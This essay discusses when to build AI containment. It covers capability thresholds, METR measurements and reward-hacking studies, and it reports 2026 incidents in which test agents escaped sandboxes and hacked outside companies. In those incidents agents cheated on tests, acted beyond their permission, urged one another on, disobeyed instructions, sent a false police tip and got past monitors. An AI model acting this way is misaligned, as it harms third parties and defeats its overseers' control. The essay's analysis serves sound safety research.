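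In the meantime, they recommended that governments pursue "resilience", which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit and absorb it. Some of their proposals would help however AI develops, including early warning systems, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They opposed policies meant to keep powerful AI in a few hands, such as licenses to build it or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They argued that such policies would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a single line of defense.

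They admitted that this involves a trade-off. Promoting open-weight models could make a superintelligence harder to control, if one ever appeared, while restricting them would worsen the ordinary problems of a powerful technology. A legal scholar notes in a Jotwell review that their argument does not extend to laws against harms that AI already causes. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said he was glad people were researching existential threats.

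Their forecast of slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI. They acknowledged this in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They expected the most dangerous abilities to reach the public within months, because open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones. They concluded that governments should hurry to strengthen the defenses of hospitals, schools and power grids. They were not optimistic, since the US government had done little even where people on both sides agreed.

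An AI that escaped its container would not have to wait for adoption either. Their claim that the risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, has a similar weakness. Babcock and colleagues had pointed out that the first tests of a very capable system might themselves be dangerous. A laboratory also uses its newest models internally before customers see them, so slow adoption by hospitals and factories does not give it more time to improve its own security.

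In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very capable AI soon, disputed six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims. Two of these bear directly on containment: that control without alignment is enough, and that people should not prepare for risks that are not yet immediate. Narayanan and Kapoor's recommendations are less extreme than the second claim suggests, since they include early warning systems and stronger infrastructure, which are preparations. However, they declined to plan for anything beyond the advanced but controllable AI they described, comparing such planning to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. Hanson made the same point with his example of the year 1000.

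They also said that AI that improves itself would make them more likely to be wrong. In a July 2026 talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until" there was some such break with the past. He took self-improvement seriously but was not "particularly losing sleep over it". They would therefore recognize that anyone who thinks self-improvement is likely within a few years has a reason to start designing containers, even if they put the odds much lower themselves.

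### Suleyman: containment first

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, also worries more about containment than alignment, but he thinks containment is urgent and very hard. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, he defined containment as the ability to monitor, curtail, control and potentially shut down a technology. He doubted that people could contain AI but thought they had to.

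Mustafa Suleyman's idea of containment is much broader than a sandbox. In an Axios interview (*AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023), he called for governments to license powerful AI systems. In his book, he also proposes outside audits, international agreements and using bottlenecks in the supply of advanced chips to gain time. In this sense, a country can fail to contain AI even if every laboratory's sandbox holds, for example if anyone can buy the chips and build another system without a sandbox.

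By late 2025 he was also applying the word to individual systems. His November essay for Microsoft AI, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, warns that people would have to contain and align a self-improving superintelligence "not just once, but constantly, in perpetuity". He wrote that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and that he had met nobody with a reassuring answer to how they could do it. He proposed building very capable systems for particular fields, such as medicine, instead of one system with open-ended autonomy.

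On January 7, 2026, he wrote on X that people were "putting the cart before the horse", because "You can't steer something you can't control." NDTV Profit's *You Can’t Steer Something You Can’t Control, Says Microsoft AI CEO* reproduces this part of the post. A news report titled *Microsoft AI CEO* also quotes him as saying, "Containment has to come first—or alignment is the equivalent of asking nicely." He used "containment" to mean setting boundaries on an AI, restricting its ability to act for itself and enforcing those limits, and "alignment" to mean getting it to care enough about people not to harm them.

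"First" may mean that a container has to be in place before anyone runs a very capable AI, which follows from not knowing the AI's goals. Babcock and colleagues had made much the same point. It may also mean that researchers should postpone alignment until they have solved containment. That doesn't follow from not knowing the goals, and it would be a bad idea if containers work only for a while. Suleyman writes that both containment and alignment are needed, so the first reading is fairer to him.

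His view is also easier to act on for containment in the technical sense than in the broad one. One company can restrict its own agents' permissions this month, but licensing laws and limits on chip supply require many governments to agree and would probably take years to put in place. If broad containment has to come before highly capable AI, governments would have to start early or companies would have to slow down.

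Suleyman accepted in September 2026 that companies might have to slow down. TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft AI, Suleyman* reports that by then he described containment more narrowly, as reducing a system's autonomy, choosing its tools and keeping it from operating outside its intended environment. On November 30 he went further, telling Axios in an interview that "if we can't align it we should not build it", according to The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). LeCun had made a similar remark in 2023, but he was explaining why there was little to fear, while Suleyman was asking companies to stop.

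Even under the newer rule, developers need containment while they train and test a system, because they usually can't tell whether they have aligned it until they have done both. Taken literally, the rule still reduces the need for containment, since a company that refuses to build any AI it can't align never has to contain a hostile one.

That period may come before alignment methods are ready. In *Import AI 461*, Clark (2026) reported in June that researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute and from a start-up called Timaeus had founded a nonprofit, Sequent. The founders thought superintelligence might arrive within a few years and were unsure whether alignment would be ready by then. They doubted that the AI companies' experimental work would give anyone confidence in a system before it was trained. They responded by doing more work on alignment, as the goals-first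 position recommends. The same doubt about alignment also supports the work of other researchers, who plan safeguards for models whose goals they do not trust.

### Capability thresholds

AI companies have adopted capability thresholds, which tie protections to measured abilities, as a compromise between starting early and waiting. This approach meets LeCun's demand for a real system to work on and gives Hanson's lookouts something definite to look for. Developers also don't have to agree on a timeline.

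Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. OpenAI promised to have safeguards in place before releasing a High model, and during development for a Critical one. With the second promise, OpenAI recognized that a sufficiently dangerous system needs safeguards before any customer uses it, which Narayanan and Kapoor tend to miss because they focus on deployment.

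Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, with stronger protections tied to one of its thresholds, which concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out, so it applied the protections as a precaution. They were intended to block dangerous requests and make the model harder to steal.

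These measures mainly restrain people who might misuse or steal a model, but one also works as containment. Anthropic limited how fast data could leave the computers that held the model. At one megabyte a second, for example, copying out a one-terabyte model would take a thief, or the model itself, more than 11 days, which would give the security team time to notice. The limit would not stop a short but damaging message.

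The protections were ready on the day of release because Anthropic had started on them beforehand. It had outlined them in its first policy, 20 months earlier. The case is therefore better evidence for starting on protections before a model reaches a threshold than for waiting until it does.

A threshold leaves enough lead time only if the company sets it far enough below the dangerous level of ability. Suppose a company tests its models every three months and needs a year to build and check a container. A model might cross the threshold just after a test, so the company has to choose a level of ability that comes at least 15 months before the dangerous one. If progress then doubles in speed, a threshold that was cautious when the company chose it can become reckless. The same gap in ability lasts only seven and a half months, and the container could be seven and a half months late.

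The company can reduce this risk by testing more often, or by requiring work on the container to begin at an earlier threshold. It can also use thresholds based on the computing power used in training, like those in Microsoft's code of conduct for AI, which TecnoAndroid describes. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training starts, so such a threshold gives months of extra notice. But computing power is only a rough guide to what a model will be able to do, and it becomes less reliable as training methods improve.

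Even skeptics about sudden change see some value in measuring AI capabilities. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list a May 2025 essay denying that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. A few months later, they were planning an early warning system to detect when AI agents had crossed thresholds they considered necessary, but not always sufficient, for large real-world effects.

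The promises attached to the thresholds are weaker than they look, because of competition. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic published a third version of its policy, which dropped its earlier commitment to pause on its own if the protections were not ready. The company argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while others went ahead. Vinge had predicted this kind of pressure in 1993. Without the earlier commitment, Anthropic may run a model with whatever containment it has instead of delaying the model until better containment is ready.

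## 2025 and 2026: how fast ability grew, and whether systems do what they are asked

Some people who would postpone containment argue that AI still can't reliably pursue even a simple objective. An AI may fail at this because it lacks the ability or because it competently pursues the wrong goal. In 2025 and 2026, researchers measured both kinds of failure, in tests and on real jobs.

### Real jobs and long tasks

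*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid for. It measures how often an agent's work is at least as good as the human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 when it released the model in November 2026, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

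The best score rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months. The rise may look more sudden than it was, because the index counts a near miss as a failure, so steady improvement in agents' work can bring many projects up to the required standard at about the same time. The best agent still fell short of the professional on nearly six projects in ten.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, instead measures the length of task that an agent can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the first five results below. The last is from May 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview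 reached the upper edge of METR's range, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Date | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | about 16 hours |

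The latest figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. Equal multiples in the table also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes, so some of the tenfold gain between GPT-4 and o1 was easier to achieve than it looks.

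METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. The models did worse where the work needed judgment. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

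### What reliability is still missing

An agent that succeeds half the time is not reliable. METR estimates reliability by fitting a curve of roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Mythos Preview had an 80 percent horizon of about 4 hours, a quarter of its 50 percent horizon, so b is 1. By this formula, it would succeed at least 99 percent of the time only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

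METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons, because they would require many more short tasks and depend heavily on the choice of curve. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that other reasonable curves could lower recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and double their 80 percent horizons. If both corrections applied in full to Mythos Preview, its 50 and 80 percent horizons would be 10.4 and 8 hours, and the same formula would put its 99 percent horizon above four hours. The published figures are therefore a poor guide to which jobs people can safely leave unchecked.

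AI companies' records suggest that agents are less reliable in ordinary work than in METR's tests. At OpenAI, agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 percent in March to 35 percent in October. Naam calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that agents reached 80 percent success only on tasks no longer than about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible tasks.

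The gap has several likely causes. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, while real work often depends on unwritten knowledge. METR also times people who are new to the task, and an expert who knows the project might finish it much faster. In METR's follow-up work, agents scored substantially lower when the grading covered the whole result instead of only what a computer could check.

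Agents also fail in ways that are easy to miss. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* describes work at OpenAI that looked finished but contained mistakes needing substantial human correction. If people have to check every result to find the bad ones, an agent that is usually right saves them less time than its success rate suggests.

An AI's incompetence protects people much less from what it can do occasionally than from what it can never do, because it may be able to try many times. An employee who succeeds one time in ten is useless for most jobs, but an agent with a 10 percent chance of breaking out of a container on each attempt has an 88 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 independent attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent. On tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded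 at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would not have helped it with the third it always failed.

### From a boat race to reward hacking

OpenAI's *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016) describes the best-known early example of specification gaming. The researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed that a high score would mean a good race. The agent instead circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats and caught fire, but on average it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

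Researchers often call such behavior reward hacking when a model does it to earn reward in training or a higher score in a test. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published by METR in June 2025, reports that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30 percent of attempts on one set of AI research tasks and in 0.7 percent on a larger set of mostly software tasks. METR attributed the higher rate to o3's ability to read the whole scoring program in the research tasks. When METR asked o3 ten times whether such cheating fitted the user's intentions, it answered no every time.

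A weakness of this kind of study is that somebody has to decide which high scores were earned honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this by making coding tests contradict the written instructions, so that an agent can pass only by ignoring them. GPT-5 passed 76 percent of one set of these impossible tasks. More capable models generally cheated more often.

The newest results look much better. In a test that OpenAI based on an incident that July, its GPT-5.6 Sol, running without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, went beyond the target it had permission to attack in 48 percent of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports a rate of zero for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also picked computer tasks that were especially likely to provoke misbehavior. GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved in 22 percent of them, three Claude models in 9.5 to 18.3 percent,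 and GPT-6 Astra in 2.4 percent.

OpenAI repeated the computer tasks with an automatic reviewer checking its models' actions. The reviewer cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 22 to 4.3 percent and GPT-6 Astra's from 2.4 to 1.8 percent. It prevented far more failures by the worse-behaved model, as one would expect if containment matters most when an AI's goals are bad. It also removed a smaller share of the better-behaved model's failures, perhaps because those that remained were harder to recognize.

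OpenAI ran these tests itself, on its own product and on rival models without whatever extra protection their makers provide. In tests that told the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. OpenAI attributed this to the model being better able to control what it writes on simple tasks and to solve problems in fewer written steps. The model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks. A low rate of visible misbehavior is less reassuring if people are also becoming less able to see why the model behaves well.

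### Why skill can raise or lower cheating

A more skilled model is better at finding a shortcut but less likely to need one. Suppose a model looks for a shortcut only when it can't do a task honestly, and takes half of the shortcuts it finds. With some invented figures, its rate of cheating would be:

| Model | Can't do the task honestly | Finds a shortcut | Cheats on ordinary tasks | Cheats on impossible tasks |
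|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 90% | 10% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Middling | 50% | 60% | 15% | 30% |
| Strong | 10% | 95% | 4.75% | 47.5% |

On ordinary tasks, the cheating rate rises and then falls as capability increases, although all three models are equally willing to cheat. A developer who saw only the fall might think that the strong model had better goals than the middling one. On impossible tasks, the rate keeps rising because no model can succeed honestly. This may be why more capable models cheated more in *ImpossibleBench*.

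The example leaves out cases where cheating scores higher than honest work, as it did for the boat, and changes in a model's willingness to cheat. A more capable model may understand better what people want, and developers can train it to respect limits, which probably explains much of GPT-6 Astra's improvement. But training can also reward cheating that nobody catches. A more capable model may also recognize tests more often, and then its measured rate of cheating could fall while its behavior elsewhere stayed the same.

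Greater skill alone may therefore not cure specification gaming. People will always want to give AI some work just beyond its abilities, so even as models improve, there will be tasks they can't do honestly.

### Will anyone know when goals can be specified?

People debating when to start containment often treat specifying an AI's goals as a future event. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) summarizes an objection by Garfinkel, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, that makes this event hard to date. Engineers already train machines to behave in subtle ways that nobody can specify exactly, such as recognizing faces or flying helicopters, so they might train machines to understand human preferences too. In that case, systems would get better at acting on human values, but there may never be a day when somebody writes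 those values down correctly.

Garfinkel also doubted arguments from the number of possible designs, such as the claim that a mind picked at random would probably be unfriendly. He pointed out that most possible ways to build an airplane leave at least one window open, but nobody expects to board a plane like that. The chance of getting a bad design depends on whether the process that produces it favors good ones.

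Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out one part, such as boredom, could ruin the future. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. Yet programs trained on photographs almost never leave out the nose. A child drawing a face from memory might, and a person listing human values might also leave out something important. A trained AI might come close enough to our values to be safe, particularly since people's values already differ.

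Grace also gave the main reply to this argument. Training might produce an AI that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goal until it is free to pursue another. Its real goal could then be almost anything. People can look at a face a program has drawn and see whether it is correct, but they can't see a system's goal. They see how the system behaves in the situations they test, and several goals may produce the same behavior there. For example, the agent that had learned to run to the end of the level seemed to be pursuing the coin until somebody moved the coin elsewhere.

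O3's answers to METR show another flaw in Garfinkel's reasoning. The answers correctly described cheating as something users did not want, yet the model had cheated anyway. Machine learning had trained it to identify people's intentions fairly well, but not to act on them reliably. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that developers can make models follow users' intentions more reliably, at least in tests.

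Even if a model behaves well in all of 300 independent tests, its true rate of misbehavior could be as high as about 1 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. That would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses. This upper limit holds only if the tests are a fair sample of real use, which they are not if the model can recognize them.

Garfinkel's objection is a problem for both sides. People who want to wait until goals can be specified may be waiting for a day that nobody could identify, and those who want containment only until that day have no clear date for ending it. A developer could instead relax containment gradually as evidence about a system's behavior accumulates. The evidence needed would depend on how much harm the system could do if the developer had misjudged its goals.

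### How the forecasts fared

Most forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who later joined METR, guessed that the longest 50 percent time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, which led METR's tests at the time, had an estimated horizon of about five hours. Weeks later, Claude Opus 4.6 came out with an estimated 12 hours. By March, Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative, though she stressed how noisy the new estimate was (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

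Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, scored 18 months of such predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies passed that level by July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

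Some forecasts, by contrast, overestimated how well AI would do real work. Naam estimates that the original AI 2027 scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in 2025, overstated by a factor of more than 100 the length of task that agents can complete in real research. This is compatible with Todd's results, because a model can do far better than expected on a mathematics test and still need constant supervision in an office.

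A hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings. At two doublings a year, roughly the rate METR measured from 2019 through 2025, agents would close it in a little over three years, which is shorter than the six-year lead time used earlier as an example. Closing the gap could take longer, because Naam found that agents inside OpenAI progressed more slowly than METR's rate between June and October.

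The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 moved the group's forecasts much earlier. Every forecaster in the update now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress substantially. Before the update, even the forecaster with the shortest timeline gave only a 50 percent chance of this happening before 2029. The forecasters' estimates of the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually every task before 2028 range from 35 to 65 percent.

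Their main evidence was a METR study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company and concluded that progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check it. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration.

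Other forecasters changed their estimates less. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the expected outcome. Paul Christiano, who is now on OpenAI's board, went further than most. Speaking for himself, he saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or somebody would overthrow the government. *Mother Jones* called the idea of an overthrow that soon an outlier even among people who fear an AI takeover.

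The record so far supports the early starters' warning that highly capable AI might come much sooner than the experts' median forecasts. It contradicts the long timelines on which Hanson, Brooks and Ng relied, but it supports Hanson and Garfinkel on early warnings. Garfinkel expected that, if progress was gradual, people would see small failures before disastrous ones. People did see small failures, from the boat in 2016 to o3 in 2025, and by 2026 developers had used such failures to build better tests. LeCun can also point to GPT-6 Astra as an example of engineers making a system safer while making it more capable. None of this shows how a system would behave if it could reliably conceal its failures, and that possibility was why Yudkowsky doubted that gradual progress would give a useful warning.

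The new forecasts leave little time for a slow project. If AI outdoes the best experts at the end of 2027, engineers should have started a six-year containment project in 2021, when most forecasters would have called it premature. If they start in December 2026, they could finish only a project that takes about a year.

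## July to December 2026: models leave their test environments

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies reported that their models had left test environments and broken into other organizations' computers. In August, a letter from the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) described the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as the first publicly confirmed unauthorized attacks that leading AI models had launched on their own. All three companies were testing how well their models could hack. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched off some of the safeguards in their products to measure everything the models could do.

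OpenAI's models escaped a container by exploiting a flaw that nobody knew about. At Anthropic and Meta, somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. The difference matters for when to start designing containment, because engineers can check a connection quickly but may need years to build software without hidden flaws.

### OpenAI's models reach Hugging Face

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks that each require an agent to attack a piece of software and retrieve a secret from it. The agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI meant agents on separate tasks to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on August 26, reports that the agents got past both limits. In July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to the test.

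Most of the attack came from an experimental model that OpenAI had never planned to release. Its agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI said the events did not affect its customers' data.

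OpenAI had some warning. An agent first reached the internet on May 26, during training, and one of the company's teams noticed forbidden internet access at about that time. But when the agents overloaded a service in early July, the people who dealt with the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. They rebuilt the service, and by July 8 the agents were online again. By July 11, 46 days after the first internet access, the agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

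Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept attacking because they had read that the published version of the test also checks whether an agent found its answer in the intended way. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the extra attacks could not have improved their scores, whereas the imaginary AGI that broke out of *Super Mario Bros.* gained points by doing so.

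Tasks that looked impossible seem to have made the agents more reckless. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Some agents refused to join in. Another hesitated because nobody had authorized an attack on a real company, but continued after a second agent told it to go ahead. This differs from the case Yudkowsky had worried about, in which an AI persuades its human keepers.

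OpenAI (2026) had described the test environment in July as highly isolated. After the attack, it withdrew the experimental model and delayed its most advanced training runs, the largest of which was still on hold in late August. It also began building more isolated sandboxes. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of models' written reasoning whenever it trains or tests a model that has access to tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It has set clearer rules about who can stop a run, and it is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible.

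### Anthropic's and Meta's models use an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that in six of those runs Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organizations. Each model's task was to find a secret on another machine in a fictional network. The models were told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests.

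In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In the last run, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic could reach only two of the three organizations at first, and neither had noticed anything.

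Spot checks would probably have missed these runs. Six in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so someone reading 1,000 random records would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding one. Before the incidents, Anthropic's software generally reviewed only a sample of records after testing. Even the full search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

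Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew much of that assessment after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident, adding stronger hints that the internet was real. The model then mentioned possible harm more often, but its behavior hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and that they had been reckless.

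In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. The research model may have stopped only by chance, because it usually continued the attack in Anthropic's reruns. Even so, Anthropic believes that keeping the tests offline, as intended, would have been enough to prevent all of the incidents.

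Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on July 23, the day it found the first signs of trouble, and had resumed them with new protections by August 31. It admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defense, the configuration of the test environment. It added a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to get out, ends the task and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before every test that the environment is offline, and to confirm that each task has a solution.

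Testers must now also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling a model that it has no access. This is sensible because a model that is wrongly told it has no access has a reason to treat whatever it finds online as part of the exercise. An instruction to stay off the internet still applies if someone has left a connection open.

Meta disclosed a similar case on August 5. *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an outside service during a hacking test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, which had told Meta about the breach. Meta did not name the service or describe the damage, but promised a full account once it had the facts. Irregular said the case involved no sandbox escape. *Meta AI model hacks outside company during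 security test* (Hamit, 2026) adds that OpenAI had reported its own case involving Irregular the day before, separate from the attack on Hugging Face.

One tester's mistake had therefore affected three of the largest AI developers. This is a drawback of the shared standards that Ord's reasoning favors, because an error in one affects everyone who uses it.

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access in some of its tests, so there was no containment to fail. Eastern Eye's *After Anthropic and OpenAI, Meta says its AI hacked another company's system* reports that agents took unauthorized actions on the open internet in 10 of 122 tests. Nearly all the incidents involved Mythos 5, which in some cases invented identities and tried to persuade real programmers to approve malicious code.

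### Ordinary websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes Claude models misusing real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and said they had done minimal harm.

Most of the incidents began when a model could not finish a task and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. One model had to do calculations with a university's public analysis tool. When the tool returned an error, the model ran its own commands on the university's server. Another model was told to fill in an online form and stop before submitting it, but it submitted the form several times. Other models obtained public data without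 paying the fee.

In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages on July 18 when it sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. The department's system marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. Anthropic did not discover the tip until September 28, and the department called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

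These models were deliberately given internet access, but the limits on what they could do there were incomplete or existed only as instructions. Haiku's instructions, for example, ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not cover submitting forms. A rule that no data may leave a machine is easier to write down than a goal, but a list of everything an agent may do on the web can omit something important, just as a stated goal can.

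Anthropic had already restricted internet access in some tests. It has since suspended live access in all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards*. The company dropped some tests and moved others offline. In trials, its new blocking tools stopped all the reported cases, which is encouraging, although Anthropic already knew what to look for in those cases.

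### Bad sandboxes or bad behavior?

Fortune reported in October that Yann LeCun thought the agents had done what people asked and the sandboxes were badly designed. McKerchar had made a similar point that summer in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, published by the security company Sophos. He saw the Hugging Face attack as mainly a failure of containment and argued that the security basics of the past three decades still decide the outcome.

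LeCun's explanation fits Irregular's tests fairly well, because Anthropic instructed the models to find a secret and its instructions set no limits on where they could look. The explanation fits the other cases less well. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task, but attacked it anyway. The model that submitted the form several times disobeyed an explicit instruction.

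LeCun's explanation also fits poorly with his earlier advice to wait. The first of Anthropic's incidents happened in January 2026, so somebody needed a good sandbox ready by then, before anyone knew how that summer's models would behave. He could reply that this was ordinary computer security, which he never opposed, and had nothing to do with controlling a superintelligence. Many advocates of early containment would accept that description. Babcock and colleagues wanted to build most of their container from existing security software.

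The cryptographer Matthew Green examined whether sandboxing is enough. OpenAI's experience suggests that one sandbox is not, since its models escaped one that the company had tested. That sandbox also had to let agents install software for their tasks, which illustrates Chalmers's point that a container can't be completely sealed and still be useful. Extra layers help, but they can share a weakness. When Anthropic ran one of its new monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor raised no alarm, because the model's written reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated.

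Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these models, said that people cannot keep control of such systems by outthinking them. If he is right, any containment will eventually fail, and work on goals is more urgent. The agents' return to the internet right after OpenAI's repairs seems to support him, although OpenAI's staff were fixing an outage and did not know they had an opponent. Once people understood what was happening, they stopped it. Hugging Face's security team worked alongside AI agents to end the attack on the company's servers, so the defenders did not have to outthink the attackers unaided.

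The Institute for Security and Technology, a research group in California, argued that containing a system is not the same as controlling it. OpenAI's missed warning illustrates the difference. The company needed a better sandbox, but it also needed someone who would hear about the forbidden internet access in May and had the authority to stop the run. Rules about who receives warnings and who can stop a run don't depend on how a model works, so a company can write them years in advance, much as aviation had licensing and accident investigation before it had jets.

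Andrew Ng and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected to the alarm over the incidents. The harm was indeed modest, with no reported injuries, but this was partly because the agents were trying to find answers to a test. Agents with the same access and a more destructive goal could have done far more damage, and the sandbox would not have stopped them.

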